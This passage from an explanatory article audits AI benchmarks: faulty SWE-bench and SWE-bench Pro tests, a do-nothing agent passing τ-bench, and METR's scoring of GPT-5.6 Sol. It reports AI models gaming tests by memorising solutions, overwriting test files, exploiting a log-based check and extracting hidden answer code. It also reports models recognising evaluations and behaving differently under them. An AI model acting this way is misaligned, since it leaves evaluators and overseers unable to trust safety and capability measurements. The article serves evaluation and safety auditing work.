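In 49 of the problems, the tests were too narrow. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it uses. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

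In another 26 problems, the tests checked for more than the task described. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems the auditors chose because a model called o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct answers is one reason a model might fail. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty, or about 16%.

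Even if only 16% of the problems were faulty, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The top score had already reached 80.9%, so a small difference between two leading models could depend on which faulty tests they happened to pass.

Some models could pass SWE-bench's tests unfairly by using information from their training data. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, so developers may include them in that data by accident. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, in places word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about this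 setting from the software's release notes.

A narrow test can fail a model that produces a different correct solution and pass one that has memorized the original solution, so auditors shouldn't assume that such a test only makes scores too low.

OpenAI had an interest in blaming the tests, because the audit examined problems its own model had failed. But it had also created SWE-bench Verified, and it published evidence that its models had seen the answers. Outsiders can check the worked examples against the public code.

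### The replacement had similar faults

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which two separate reviews then examined. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

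The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. This suggests a language model may be worse at noticing a missing check than an unfair one, though the engineers could also have been too strict. Auditors who screen tests with a model therefore have a reason to look for missing checks by hand. Neither review covered tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

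A model can still pass a broken task. The top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It may have guessed what an unfair test required, remembered the solution, or submitted an incomplete fix that the test didn't catch.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks.

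### Credit for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audits tests for AI agents, which usually give the agent a job, such as changing a flight booking, and check the outcome automatically. The researchers studied 17 benchmarks that major developers used or that had won awards, then drew up a checklist. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they suspected.

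The checklist distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete the task only when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if the automatic check passes only when the agent has completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity.

One audited test, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, but it passes if the booking database hasn't changed.

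An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested one that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an earlier agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. Like the pump whose bypass was on in every test, the do-nothing agent could not violate the requirement.

The 38 points can't be subtracted from every agent's score, because a good agent also earns credit for refusing correctly. But a score of 35% was no evidence that an agent could handle bookings. Running a do-nothing agent is a very easy way to plant a fault, and an auditor could do it on almost any test of this kind.

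Other benchmarks had faults in both directions. The effects in the table are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Ability it should measure | Fault | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Lancer | adding features to software | agents could overwrite the test files | up to 100%, with no task solved |
| KernelBench | writing programs for graphics chips | tests varied the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | about 31 points too high |
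| OSWorld | using a computer | websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 web-browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on those tasks |
| CVE-Bench | attacking websites with known weaknesses | the check looked for an attack command in a log, even if the command never ran | 32.5 points too high |

The CVE-Bench fault came from a check that accepted a sign of success instead of actual success. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request. The "REVERSERS LOCKED" message on the cockpit display was a similar sign. The researchers found another fault in the same benchmark after agents passed one type of attack every time in trial runs. The agents had a shortcut to the server they were supposed to reach through the website. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the corrections reduced the overestimate.

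Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find such tasks, because a problem with a weak test that the model passed every time would not have been among the 138 audited. To find false passes, auditors have to examine successes as well as failures.

### One model, three scores

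A scoring rule can greatly change a result even when nobody disputes what the model did. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model works.

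METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
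| --- | --- | --- |
| counts it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts it as success | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and behind Claude Mythos. This rule suits a test of how much work the model completes as instructed, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly.

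Counting cheating as success has the opposite problem, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a safety policy required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would not need them under METR's usual rule but would under either of the others. The policy should set the rule for treating cheating before anyone runs the test, because a developer who chooses the rule afterwards can decide whether the safeguards apply.

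METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. The conclusion may well be right, but an auditor should notice that it rests largely on evidence from outside METR's test, some of it from the company under assessment.

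OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Publishing all three estimates was more useful than publishing only the usual one, because readers could see how much the estimates depended on the rule.

### Models that can recognise a test

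Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about them, such as whether the user had a real need or was assessing the model.

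The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more like a test than a randomly chosen record from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

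These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or change their behaviour. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming the models answer honestly. The scores may also partly reflect style, since every judging model, regardless of which company made it, rated records produced by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use.

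The effect on behaviour is less clear. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models, which anyone can download, harmful requests from a safety benchmark called HarmBench and varied the prompt's description of the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, so testing them that way would have made them look safer.

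But when the prompt said the situation was real, compliance fell even further, to 12.2%. So a few words unrelated to the harmful request can change a safety score. The result also doesn't fit the simple explanation that models behave well only when they think someone is testing them.

The scoring method affected the results here too. When a language model judged the responses, 21 of 140 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect of the wording. When the researchers searched the same responses for keywords, only one did.

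Other studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they mention being in a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that did so refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and prompts from real use.

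Researchers can test for a causal effect by changing that internal activity. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though suppressing a feature might also affect behaviour in other ways.

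An auditor who sees a model pass a safety test therefore needs to know whether the model could recognise that it was being tested. If it could, the pass is good evidence about situations that look like tests but weaker evidence about ordinary use, as with Volkswagen's cars on the dynamometer. This problem can arise even if nobody designed the model to behave differently during tests. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is along with its results.

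In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Declining seems better than recording a pass with a footnote that readers might miss.

### From capability scores to safety decisions

Most of these audits examined capability tests, and there is now strong evidence that such tests contain serious faults. Much less evidence is readily available about evaluations that a law or a company's safety policy requires. Those evaluations are written by different people and for different purposes than capability tests, so the share that are broken may not be 30%.

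The two kinds of test overlap. OpenAI says tracking progress in software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A fault in a coding benchmark can therefore affect a safety decision, although a company would normally consider other evidence too.

On an ordinary benchmark, a test that rejects correct answers gives the model too low a score. If the developer takes a low score to mean that the model is safe to release, the same error can hide a dangerous ability and let the model pass a safety requirement it should fail. The faulty check in CVE-Bench would have the opposite effect. It would make a model look better at attacking websites than it is, and might lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

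An auditor of a dangerous-capability test should therefore look especially hard for anything that lowers the score. Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends an automatic solver to show that each task can be completed. The auditor can run one to see whether the test accepts a known correct solution, then try a correct solution with a different approach. If the test rejects either one, a low score is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. The do-nothing agent is still worth running, but on this kind of test it mainly reveals false alarms.
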